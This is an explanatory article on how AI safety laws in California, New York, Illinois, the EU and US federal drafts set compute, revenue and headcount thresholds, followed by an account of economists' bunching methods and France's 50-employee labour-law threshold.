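# Headcount and Compute Thresholds for AI Safety Obligations

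## What a regulatory threshold is and which ones AI laws use

A regulatory threshold is a rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and imposes duties on those above it. For example, labour codes reserve some duties for firms with more than a set number of employees, tax authorities collect value-added tax only from traders above a set turnover, and bank supervisors apply their strictest rules to the banks with the most assets. Since 2023, governments have also used thresholds to decide which AI developers must publish safety plans, assess their models for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents.

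A threshold's trigger is the quantity it measures. AI safety laws and proposals can use four triggers: headcount (the number of people a firm employs, as the relevant law counts them), training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), capability (what the model can do in tests), and the firm's revenue or spending. The choice matters more now that a small team can train or adapt a highly capable model, because a headcount threshold would exempt that team, while a compute threshold might not.

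### Why legislators draw a line at all

The American frontier AI laws target a narrow class of harm. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

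Nobody can directly measure the risk a developer poses, so legislators need a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Suppose the duties would lower the expected harm from a developer by *b* dollars a year, and complying costs *F* dollars a year. A regulator who knew *b* would impose the duties wherever *b* exceeds *F*. Regulators see only some quantity *x*, such as employees or training compute, so the best they can do is estimate the average *b* among developers with that *x*. If this average rises steadily with *x* and equals *F* at some point, covering every developer above that point does as well as any rule based on *x* alone. Most of the disagreement about AI thresholds is about whether the average does rise steadily with *x*.

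When the link between *x* and *b* is loose, a threshold errs in both directions. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* calls one error over-inclusion, a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. The other error, under-inclusion, leaves dangerous systems outside a regime meant to cover them.

The usual case for exempting small firms is that writing a safety framework or hiring an outside auditor is largely a fixed compliance cost, *F*, which does not grow with the firm. A hypothetical cost of $2 million a year would be 20% of revenue for a company with $10 million in revenue, but 0.02% for one with $10 billion. The case is strong in workplace regulation because the potential harm also shrinks with the firm, since an employer with ten workers can injure only ten of them.

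Catastrophic risk does not shrink with firm size in the same way. Suppose that the same $2 million of compliance cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. The expected saving is $10 million a year whether the developer employs 20 people or 20,000. Firm size matters only indirectly, if small firms are less likely to have dangerous models or if the cost would drive useful small firms out of business. California's legislators accepted the indirect link for the time being. In SB 53's findings, they mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but add that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

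A trigger also has to work in practice. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the act's definitions every year and consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover it, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Headcount and revenue do well on all three criteria because payroll records and company accounts already exist. A developer can plan its training compute in advance, though outsiders mostly depend on the developer's own records to check it. Capability is the most closely connected to harm but the hardest to know beforehand, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

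### The technical terms

A modern AI model is, physically, a very large collection of numbers called weights or parameters. During training a developer's computers adjust those numbers, over and over, until the model's outputs are good. Each adjustment takes a great deal of simple arithmetic, and one addition or multiplication of this kind is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. (FLOP counts a total. FLOP per second, which looks confusingly similar in print, measures the speed of a chip.)

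American laws repeatedly use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. A single chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform them, and ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ is a tenth as large, or less than twelve days on the same ten thousand chips. Both thresholds apply to the computation used to make a model, not the computation the finished model uses to answer questions.

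The state laws apply to "foundation models", which they define as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Under these laws, a foundation model is a "frontier model" if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. In everyday speech, "frontier model" refers more loosely to a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, so a model can fit one meaning but not the other.

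Three practices complicate any rule about training compute, because each lets a developer obtain abilities without using all the compute needed to create them. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, for example on medical records or computer code, and usually takes a small fraction of the original training compute. Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives the new model much of the stronger model's behaviour with relatively little compute. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A handful of people can therefore modify a model that was very expensive for someone else to train. Whether their version counts as a frontier model depends on how the law adds up the training operations.

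All three state laws say, in the same sentence, that the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. It is difficult to decide what to count under that sentence when a firm modifies someone else's model.

### The laws and their values

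As of December 2026, three American states and the European Union have laws on the most capable general-purpose models, and Congress has a draft and a bill.

| Law | Trigger and value | Main duties above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; "large" developers also have more than $500m revenue in the previous year | All frontier developers: transparency report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days. Large ones: published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
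| New York RAISE Act, after March 2026 amendments | Same as California | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also undergo a yearly independent audit from January 2028 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
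| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of "systemic risk", which the developer can rebut | Evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
| Great American AI Act (US) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with a revenue test | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports, outside audits | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
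| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (US) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP. "Large": over $50m revenue and at least $1bn AI spending in 36 months. "Very large": over $5bn and at least $10bn | Large developers: safety framework and yearly audit. Very large ones: assessment by licensed outside organisations | Introduced July 2026; under revision |

Writing about the Illinois act, Dunne (2026) says the three state laws look intentionally coordinated, with California covering transparency, New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding the audit. All three use the same two-step test. Training compute determines whether a company counts as a frontier developer, and revenue then determines whether it counts as a large one, which has heavier duties.

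A developer below the revenue line must therefore still publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a frontier model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from false statements about catastrophic risk. The laws also set no minimum headcount. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts a single individual as a "person" who can be a frontier developer, as does the Illinois bill as printed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A twelve-person company that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would be a frontier developer in all three states. Developers below the revenue line still get lighter treatment. New York's main civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply to large frontier developers.

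New York's test originally differed from California's. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a requirement that the computation cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It also covered distilled models, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Amendments replaced both provisions with California's language. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the governor's signature on them to 27 March 2026. New York still exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

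Illinois followed in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies its act as the first state law to require independent safety audits. The act takes effect at the start of 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit requirement does not apply until January 2028. The cost of an audit is largely fixed, and Illinois requires one only above the $500 million revenue threshold.

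Article 51 of the EU act instead covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to belong to this category, but its developer can rebut the presumption by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of business users. In effect, the EU uses capability as the legal standard and compute as the first screen. The choice of 10²⁵ FLOP is disputed.

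The American laws also use capability thresholds, but each company sets its own. A fixed number in the statute determines which developers are large enough to have to publish a framework. In it, they must describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

The federal drafts began in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft's frontier provisions closely track the state laws, with some changes, including penalties of up to $1 million a day. The narrower FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced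 on 23 July and referred to two House committees.

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds spending to the test by requiring a developer to exceed set amounts of both revenue and AI development expenditure over the preceding 36 months. The revenue threshold of $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, far less than the states' $500 million. A laboratory that has spent a billion dollars but sold little could therefore be "large" under the federal bill and not under any state law. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the spending test as a way to leave start-ups alone, in a statement in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

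These thresholds can change, but the process differs by law. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The European Commission can amend its thresholds itself, and the EU AI Act names improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a Commerce Department official would set each threshold where it best separates developers whose activities present catastrophic risk from those whose activities do not, taking algorithmic efficiency into account. But the official could only raise the thresholds, even though better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold.

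The 10²⁶ figure dates from a 2023 Biden executive order, issued when no model on the market had crossed it. The Center for Data Innovation argues that the legal definitions have no strong technical basis. However, three legislatures have adopted the figure, copying it from one another, which is of some use to a company that would otherwise face three different tests.

No federal statute overrides the state laws so far. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), published on 29 November, lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement as the main federal attempts to override them, none with the force of a statute. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects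 of the three state acts. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead make the federal rules a floor and let more protective state laws stand. In that case, where a state sets its threshold might help decide whether its law survives, since a law that covers more developers is arguably more protective.

### Where AI law counts employees

Employee counts appear in AI legislation mostly to reduce the burden on small firms. The clearest example is the EU's AI Act, which uses the general European definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise from a 2003 Commission recommendation. Such a firm has fewer than 250 staff and either annual turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. Staff are counted as full-time equivalents over a year, so two half-time workers count as one. A firm must normally include the employees of companies that control it or that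 it controls, and it loses its status only after exceeding the limits for two years in a row.

Firms that meet the definition have a lighter burden but the same underlying duties. Small and medium-sized providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, can submit simplified technical documentation. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower. A company with 200 staff and €40 million in turnover therefore faces a maximum of €1.2 million, while one with 300 staff and the same turnover faces €15 million. The act as adopted in 2024 sets fines for providers of general-purpose models in a separate article, which does not include the lower cap.

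In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have extended several of these reliefs to "small mid-caps", tripling the staff limit for those reliefs. Small mid-caps are firms too large to be SMEs but with fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. The proposal did not add a headcount test to Article 51, where the presumption for models above 10²⁵ FLOP applies regardless of how many people the developer employs.

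Under the European definition, a small or medium-sized enterprise must meet the staff limit but only one of the two financial limits. An independent AI laboratory with 100 employees, little revenue and a large balance sheet full of investors' money can therefore qualify, and can claim the reliefs if it also sells a high-risk system. Legislators wrote the definition for manufacturers and shops, where few workers and low turnover usually mean a small business.

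Colorado used a staff limit more directly. Its 2024 AI act dealt with discrimination by automated systems in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and it distinguished developers, who build such systems, from deployers, who use them on people. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* points out that firms which intentionally and substantially modify a system also count as developers. The staff limit exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees from the risk-management programme, the impact assessments and the public website statement, provided that they did not train the system on their own data and met some further conditions. They still had to use reasonable care and notify the people affected.

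Colorado's legislators evidently did not trust headcount alone, and they also made the exemption depend on whether a firm trains the system on its own data. A firm of 30 people that retrained a hiring system on its own records could change how the system behaved, so the exemption no longer applied to it.

Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the 2024 act on 14 May 2026, about seven weeks before the 2024 act was due to take effect. Broadband Breakfast describes the new act as notice-based and quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, as saying that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Whether or not the new act includes a staff limit, the 2024 exemption was for businesses that use decision-making software and never applied to the training of frontier models.

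No frontier safety law in force in December 2026 uses headcount as its main trigger, and neither do the New York and Illinois acts that take effect in January. The definitions in the three state acts, the EU's criteria for designating a model, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced contain no employee test. The state laws do cover employees as potential whistleblowers. Illinois, for example, defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

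A headcount threshold for frontier duties is therefore still a proposal, with no track record. European governments, however, have imposed labour-law duties at fixed employee counts for decades, and economists have studied how firms behave as they approach those counts.

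## How economists measure avoidance from the number of firms below a line

A firm that stays at 49 employees to escape a duty that starts at 50 looks the same in official records as a firm that does not need a fiftieth worker. Economists seldom know a firm's motive, so they study how many firms there are of each size. Without a rule, that number should change gradually from one size to the next. If many firms practise avoidance, which means actually changing their size or conduct to stay below a threshold, more firms than expected will have 49 employees and fewer than expected will have 50 or slightly more. Economists call the concentration just below the threshold bunching and use it to estimate how strongly firms respond to the rule.

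Researchers developed the method on income tax returns, so much of what they know about its weaknesses comes from studying taxpayers. The reasoning is the same for employee counts.

### Notches and kinks

A notch is a jump in a firm's total cost when it crosses a threshold. A kink is a change in marginal cost, so each employee past the threshold costs more than those before it, but the total does not jump. A duty to write a safety plan that begins at fifty employees creates a notch, because the firm takes on the whole cost when it hires its fiftieth employee. A higher payroll tax on each employee beyond the forty-ninth creates a kink.

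A made-up example shows why the two show up differently in the data. Suppose every firm has an ideal size, and a firm *d* employees short of it loses 500 × *d*² euros of profit a year. A firm one worker short loses €500 a year, and a firm six short loses €18,000.

Now suppose a safety plan costs €20,000 a year for any firm with 50 or more employees. A firm whose ideal size is 50 gives up €500 of profit to save €20,000, so it stays at 49. A firm whose ideal size is 55 gives up €18,000, which is still less than the plan costs, so it also stays at 49. A firm whose ideal size is 56 would lose €24,500 by shrinking, so it pays for the plan instead. Every firm with an ideal size from 50 to 55 ends up at 49, and no firm has 50 to 55 employees. Economists call the firm with the largest ideal size that still gains by shrinking, here 55, the marginal buncher.

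If a tax of €1,000 a year on each employee beyond the forty-ninth replaced the plan, every firm above the line would drop one worker, since that would cost €500 and save €1,000. No firm would drop a second, which would cost a further €1,500. Firms that wanted 50 employees would move to 49, firms that wanted 51 would move to 50, and so on, so firms would pile up at 49 without leaving a gap above it.

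### A worked example

Suppose that without a rule there would be 100 firms at every headcount from 45 to 55 and just above, though real firms are less evenly distributed. A duty then starts at 50 employees, and a researcher counts the firms at each size.

| Employees | Firms without the rule | Firms with the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 48, each size | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 49 | 100 | 220 | +120 |
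| 50 to 55, each size | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| 56 and just above, each size | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The second column is the counterfactual distribution, the estimated spread of firm sizes without the threshold. The 120 extra firms at 49 are the excess mass. The missing mass is the 20 firms absent from each of six larger sizes, a total of 120. The two are equal because every firm missing from the upper sizes is at 49 instead.

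The standard formula connects the excess to the distance firms moved. Let *N* be the largest size that escapes the duty, here 49, let *h*₀(*n*) be the counterfactual number of firms at size *n*, and let Δ*N* be the largest response, the number of employees that the marginal buncher gives up. If every firm in that range moves, the excess *B* is the area under the counterfactual distribution between *N* and *N* + Δ*N*:

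*B* = ∫ *h*₀(*n*) d*n*, from *N* to *N* + Δ*N*, which is roughly *h*₀(*N*) × Δ*N*

The approximation is good when the counterfactual density is nearly flat over the range. Dividing the excess by the density gives Δ*N* ≈ 120 / 100 = 1.2 employees.

The 1.2 figure is too small for the firms that moved. Twenty firms came down from each size between 50 and 55, giving up between one and six workers each, for an average of 3.5 and a total of 420 jobs. The 1.2 is the average willingness to shrink across all firms, including those that didn't move. If a fifth of firms are willing to shrink by up to six workers and the rest by none, the average is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

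Waseem's doctoral thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, gives a version of the formula that allows for stayers. If a share *a* of the firms in the range does not respond, then *B* ≈ *h*₀(*N*) × (1 − *a*) × Δ*N*. In the example, 80 of every 100 firms stayed, so *a* is 0.8 and Δ*N* is 1.2 / 0.2 = 6, which matches the response of the firm that went from 55 to 49.

The step from 1.2 to 6 depends on why the 80 firms stayed. Some may face what economists call optimization frictions, such as slow dismissals, unexpired contracts, or an owner who has never heard of the rule. If these frictions fade as firms learn and contracts end, bunching will grow over time. Other firms may have weighed the choice and decided that keeping the workers was worth more to them than avoiding the duty, which gives no reason to expect growth.

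### From tax kinks to tax notches

Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, showed how to use bunching to estimate the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage by which reported income rises when the share people keep of each extra dollar rises by 1 percent. The more people adjust their income to stop at the edge of a tax bracket, the higher the estimated elasticity. In American tax returns, he found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, but only among the self-employed. He also found bunching where the first income tax bracket begins, but at no other kink in the tax schedule.

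Saez needed a counterfactual, and he in effect drew a straight line across the gap between the income densities on either side of the kink. Raj Chetty and colleagues replaced the line with a flexible curve in 2011, and their procedure became the standard one. For firm sizes it would run as follows. The researcher counts the firms at each size *j* and marks out a range around the threshold, say 48 to 55, where the rule may have disturbed the counts. A regression then fits the counts *c* to a polynomial in size:

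*c*ⱼ = β₀ + β₁*j* + β₂*j*² + … + βₚ*j*ᵖ + γⱼ

The γⱼ terms apply only to sizes inside the marked range, so only firms outside that range shape the fitted curve. The polynomial without the γ terms is the counterfactual, and subtracting it from the actual counts gives the excess and missing mass. Researchers usually calculate a margin of error by resampling the regression's residuals many times and re-estimating.

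The lower edge of the range is usually easy to see on a graph because bunching is sharp. The upper edge is harder to see because the missing firms are spread thinly over many sizes. Waseem's procedure starts with an upper edge just above the line and raises it in small steps, refitting each time, until the missing mass equals the excess mass. The match between 120 and 120 would then be built into the estimate, so it could not count as evidence for the estimate.

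*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem 2012, published in revised form in 2013) brought frictions into the method. Pakistan's income tax applied a single rate to a person's whole income, and that rate rose at each bracket. A self-employed person who earned one rupee more than 500,000 owed an extra 12,500 rupees, so someone who earned 505,000 worked more than someone who earned 500,000 but took home less. Economists call such an income strictly dominated, because no preference for work or money could justify choosing it. Without frictions nobody would earn such an income, so the presence of people who do is evidence of frictions.

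About 90 percent of wage earners in these dominated ranges stayed there, as did 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem divided the observed bunching by the share who did respond and concluded that, without frictions, bunching would be ten times larger for wage earners and two to five times larger for the self-employed. The underlying elasticities were still modest, about 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed. A notch is such a strong incentive that even people who respond weakly to tax rates will bunch below it. By the same logic, a crowd of firms at 49 employees is weak evidence that firms' size is very sensitive to costs in general.

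Studies from other countries also find large frictions. In Britain, *Frictions and taxpayer responses* (2020) examined 40 years of tax thresholds and found that fewer than a quarter of employees bunched at notches, even where doing so would have given them more money and more leisure. Ramadorai and Anagol found that small businesses in South Africa bunched more sharply if they paid a tax practitioner. They attribute this mainly to lower frictions and less to a stronger underlying response, so a sharp spike below a threshold may partly reflect how many firms have an adviser.

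Since nobody can say exactly how many people stay above a notch because of frictions, Kleven and Waseem calculated low and high estimates of the response. The share of people who stay in the dominated range gives the low estimate, because the reward for moving shrinks with distance from the notch and people farther up are likelier to stay. The point where the actual distribution rejoins the counterfactual gives the high estimate, because it reflects the most responsive people.

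The two calculations give different answers if the 120 invented firms that moved came mostly from near the line, with 45 from size 50, 35 from 51, 20 from 52, 10 from 53, 5 from 54 and 5 from 55. The gap at 50 then implies that 45 percent of firms respond, so the largest response is 1.2 / 0.45, or about 2.7 employees. The counts rejoin the counterfactual only at 56, which gives a largest response of 6 employees. Both calculations gave 6 in the original example only because the same share of firms left every size.

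Headcount duties rarely create an indisputably dominated range. A firm's fiftieth worker may bring in more than the duty costs, so having 50 employees may not be a mistake. A researcher who assumes that friction keeps all 80 stayers in place will therefore tend to overstate how far firms would move without it.

The method also misses firms that close, leave the country or never open because of the threshold. A firm just above the line is unlikely to close or leave, since it could drop one worker instead. For much larger firms, shrinking to 49 workers is no longer attractive, and some may shut down or never open. These firms don't add to the excess just below the line, and the curve is fitted only to the larger firms that remain, so it doesn't count them either.

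By the time Kleven reviewed the field in 2016, the method had spread well beyond tax. In *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021), Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert list applications to fuel-economy rules, labour regulations, prescription drug insurance and marathon finishing times. They also criticise the polynomial procedure that Kleven summarises.

### The identification critique

The objection is that a cluster of firms at the line could mean either that firms respond strongly to the threshold or that many firms' ideal size was already close to it, and the cluster alone cannot show which. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, describe this as one equation with two unknowns. Economists cannot observe how firms would have been distributed without the threshold across the range that the bunching firms left.

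In the invented payroll tax example, 100 firms have each ideal size and each firm above the line drops one worker, so the researcher sees 200 firms at 49 and 100 at every other size. The final counts would be identical if only 50 firms had an ideal size of 50, only 50 had an ideal size of 51, and each firm above the line dropped up to two workers without going below 49. The firms from 50 and 51 would bring the count at 49 to 200, and the 100 firms from 52 would move to 50. Firms respond twice as strongly in the second case, but a researcher could not tell the two cases apart from any count of firms under that one rule. Blomquist and colleagues prove the general result for kinks in a standard model of taxpayers, showing that for any positive elasticity, some smooth distribution of preferences reproduces the observed incomes exactly.

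Kleven's review and Saez's paper defend the straight line as a good approximation when the kink is small, since any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short range. Blomquist and colleagues answer that this argument is circular, because the width of the range depends on the elasticity, which is what the researcher is trying to find. They raise a similar objection to the polynomial, which fits the data outside the range but cannot be confirmed by any data inside it.

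To see how much the assumption matters, they used the same 1960s tax returns of American married couples as Saez and looked at the kink where the marginal rate rose from 0 to about 16 percent. Saez's method gave an elasticity of 0.088 when they ignored incomes within $1,000 of the kink and 0.390 when they ignored those within $4,000. They then replaced the straight line with a weaker assumption, that the density of preferences stays between its values at the two ends of the range. The possible elasticities then ran from 0.036 to 0.144 with the narrow range and from 0 to 1.516 with the wide one.

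Notches work better in theory. Bertanha and colleagues prove that a notch can identify the elasticity whatever the distribution of abilities, provided there are no frictions. The upper end of the empty interval shows where the marginal buncher would have settled. In the orderly example of the safety plan, a researcher would see no firms from 50 to 55 and could read off the answer of six without estimating a counterfactual. Blomquist and colleagues reply that this result relies on a particular functional form for preferences, and that real data generally contain no such gaps. In the table above, 80 firms remain at each size, so the researcher has to go back to a fitted curve.

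The critics agree that bunching shows a response. Blomquist and colleagues accept that bunching exactly at a kink means the elasticity is above zero, as long as preferences vary smoothly. They doubt the estimates of its size, so most of the replies examine what researchers can infer about size under weaker assumptions.

Bertanha and colleagues propose a limit on how steeply the hidden distribution can rise or fall. For self-employed married Americans near the Earned Income Tax Credit's kink, a conservative limit gave an elasticity of at least 0.48, against 0.77 from Saez's method. A model that used other facts about each taxpayer gave 0.55. The assumption matters in practice, because a well-known formula puts the best top tax rate at 48 percent if the elasticity is 0.48 and 37 percent if it is 0.77. The methods agreed for unmarried self-employed people. Bertanha and colleagues advise running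 several methods routinely and being wary when the answers diverge.

Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, gets upper and lower limits from a condition on the distribution's shape called bi-log-concavity, which rules out sharp spikes and deep hollows without assuming a particular curve. He checked it against 27 published bunching studies from leading journals, two thirds of which showed a reference distribution, such as incomes before a reform or in a place without the rule. The condition usually held. Most of the failures were small, and they occurred mainly where people were choosing something other than an amount of money. Headcount is not an amount of money, so testing the condition is more important in studies of employee thresholds than in tax studies.

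Some policy questions can be answered without the disputed elasticity, at least in the case of a kink. Moore shows that a government can use the existing distribution of incomes alone to calculate how much revenue it would gain or lose by moving the edge of a tax bracket.

### What the data must be like

The method needs many firms. If the count at each size varies by chance, its typical error is about the square root of the count. With 100 firms per size, a shortfall of 120 across six sizes is well above the random variation of about 24. With 10 firms per size, the same behaviour produces a shortfall of 12 against variation of about 8, and with one firm per size the shortfall would be too small to detect. There are too few frontier AI developers for this kind of study, and the small number of large models also makes it hard to test whether models bunch below a compute line.

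The method also assumes that firm sizes would be smoothly distributed without the threshold. If firms in a trade normally have seven crews of seven, there will be a bulge at 49 workers even without the law. Rounding can also create bulges. Self-employed Pakistanis often declared incomes in round numbers, and the tax brackets also ended at round numbers, so Kleven and Waseem had to compare each bracket edge with equally round incomes where the tax rate didn't change. *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, the World Bank's guide to the method, notes that firm sizes roughly follow a log-normal curve, with many small firms and a long tail of large ones, so researchers have some idea of what shape to expect.

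Bunching that moves when the threshold moves is better evidence of avoidance than any fitted curve. Waseem's thesis examines a Pakistani rule under which companies paid either a tax on profits or a small tax on sales, whichever was higher. For most companies the two taxes were equal at a profit of 1.43 percent of sales, and their reported profits bunched there. When the government removed the sales tax in 2008, the bunching disappeared. The government restored the tax at its old rate in 2009 and doubled the rate in 2010, and the bunching then moved to 2.86 percent.

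Researchers also need an accurate measure of size. Firms that misreport, declaring a figure below the threshold when the true one is above it, produce the same pile as real avoidance, though no job disappears. Saez found that a simple model of tax evasion could explain the bunching he saw among the self-employed. In the Pakistani company data, real changes in output could explain the main group's bunching only if a 1 percent rise in the reward for producing raised output by 133 percent. Waseem therefore concludes that most of the bunching came from how companies reported their costs. A second record from another source can help separate misreporting from real changes. Kleven and Waseem compared wage earners' declared incomes with what their employers reported, and estimated that about two thirds of the wage earners' response was real.

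Finally, no other rule should start at the same line. In Pakistan, many wage earners with incomes under 500,000 rupees did not have to file a tax return, and the tax rate also rose at 500,000, so bunching there could have come from either rule. Kleven and Waseem used a 2008 reform of the tax schedule to separate the effects and found that the filing rule mattered little. Labour law often attaches several duties to one headcount, as France does at 50 employees, and without a similar reform the bunching shows only their combined effect.

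## France's 50-employee threshold and the dispute over what it shows

French labour law is the best-known case of a headcount threshold, because many duties begin at 50 employees and tax records cover almost every firm. In the period economists have studied, roughly 1995 to 2015, a firm that reached 50 employees had to organise elections for a works council, a body of staff representatives with its own budget and paid time for its members. It also had to set up a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, accept a union representative if workers wanted one, send the labour administration details of every employment contract each month, and follow a more demanding procedure for large redundancies. Firms above certain sales or asset limits also needed an outside auditor.

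The labour code counts full-time equivalents, including agency workers in proportion to their time at the firm but excluding apprentices. A firm had to elect a works council only after it had 50 or more employees by this count for at least 12 of the previous 36 months, and it then had a year to comply. Profit-sharing became mandatory after six months at that size in one accounting year.

In French tax records, far more firms declare 49 employees than 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, show this drop in French manufacturing and find no similar bulge below 50 in American data. French firms also seem to get stuck at 49. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees kept exactly that headcount for two years running, compared with 4 percent of those with 47 and 2 percent of those with 52.

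### A model of the firm that stays small

Garicano and colleagues explain the spike with a model in which managers differ in ability and better managers run larger firms. A manager of ability α who employs *n* workers produces output worth α*n*ᶿ. The exponent θ measures returns to scale and lies between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.5, doubling the workforce raises output by only 41 percent, because the manager has less attention to give each worker. Every worker costs a wage *w*. Above *N*, the largest exempt size, here 49, the duties multiply the cost of each worker by τ and add a fixed cost *F*:

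profit = α*n*ᶿ − *wn*, if *n* ≤ 49

profit = α*n*ᶿ − τ*wn* − *F*, if *n* > 49

Because the factor τ applies to all of a firm's workers, including the first 49, the duties create a notch unless *F* is negative enough to offset τ.

Managers whose ideal size is somewhat above 49 hold their firms there, and abler ones cross the line and pay. For the marginal buncher, staying at 49 and jumping to some larger size *n*ᵣ are equally profitable:

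αᵣ × 49ᶿ − 49*w* = αᵣ × *n*ᵣᶿ − τ*wn*ᵣ − *F*

The left side is the profit from staying at 49 employees, and the right side is the profit from growing and complying. The illustration sets θ at 0.5, the extra cost per worker at 1 percent (τ = 1.01) and the fixed cost at 0.07 of a yearly wage. With these values, a manager who is indifferent between the two options would have 60 employees if the firm grew.

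A reader can check this by hand, measuring all amounts in yearly wages. A manager hires until one more worker adds as much as that worker costs. When θ is 0.5, an extra worker adds α / (2√*n*), and above the threshold that worker costs 1.01. A manager who chooses 60 workers under the rule therefore has α = 2 × 1.01 × √60, or about 15.65. The table shows what this manager earns in each case.

| Choice | Output | Wages and cost of the duties | Profit |
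|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, ideal size of about 61 | 122.4 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| Rule in force, stay at 49 | 109.5 | 49.0 | 60.5 |
| Rule in force, grow to 60 and comply | 121.2 | 60.7 | 60.5 |

Firms that would otherwise have between 49 and about 61 workers stay at 49. For a firm at the top of that range, the duties would cost about 0.7 of one worker's pay, yet they stop it from hiring 12 people. Profit changes very little near a firm's ideal size, so a firm loses little by staying somewhat too small, and a small compliance cost can prevent many hires. Garicano and colleagues chose these values to make the pattern easy to see, and their estimates for France are different.

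### From the shape of the distribution to a cost

Their tax data cover about 2.2 million firms a year from 1995 to 2007. The main estimate uses the 41,067 manufacturing firms with between 10 and 1,000 employees in 2000.

The estimate depends on firm sizes following a power law, so a graph of the number of firms against size is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In France the line breaks at 50 workers and continues at a lower level with a similar slope. A one-off cost of crossing the threshold would produce a cluster of firms at 49 workers and a gap just above, but it would not lower the line for firms with several hundred workers. A cost per worker would, because it makes every large firm somewhat smaller. Garicano and colleagues therefore calculate τ mainly from the size of the downward shift.

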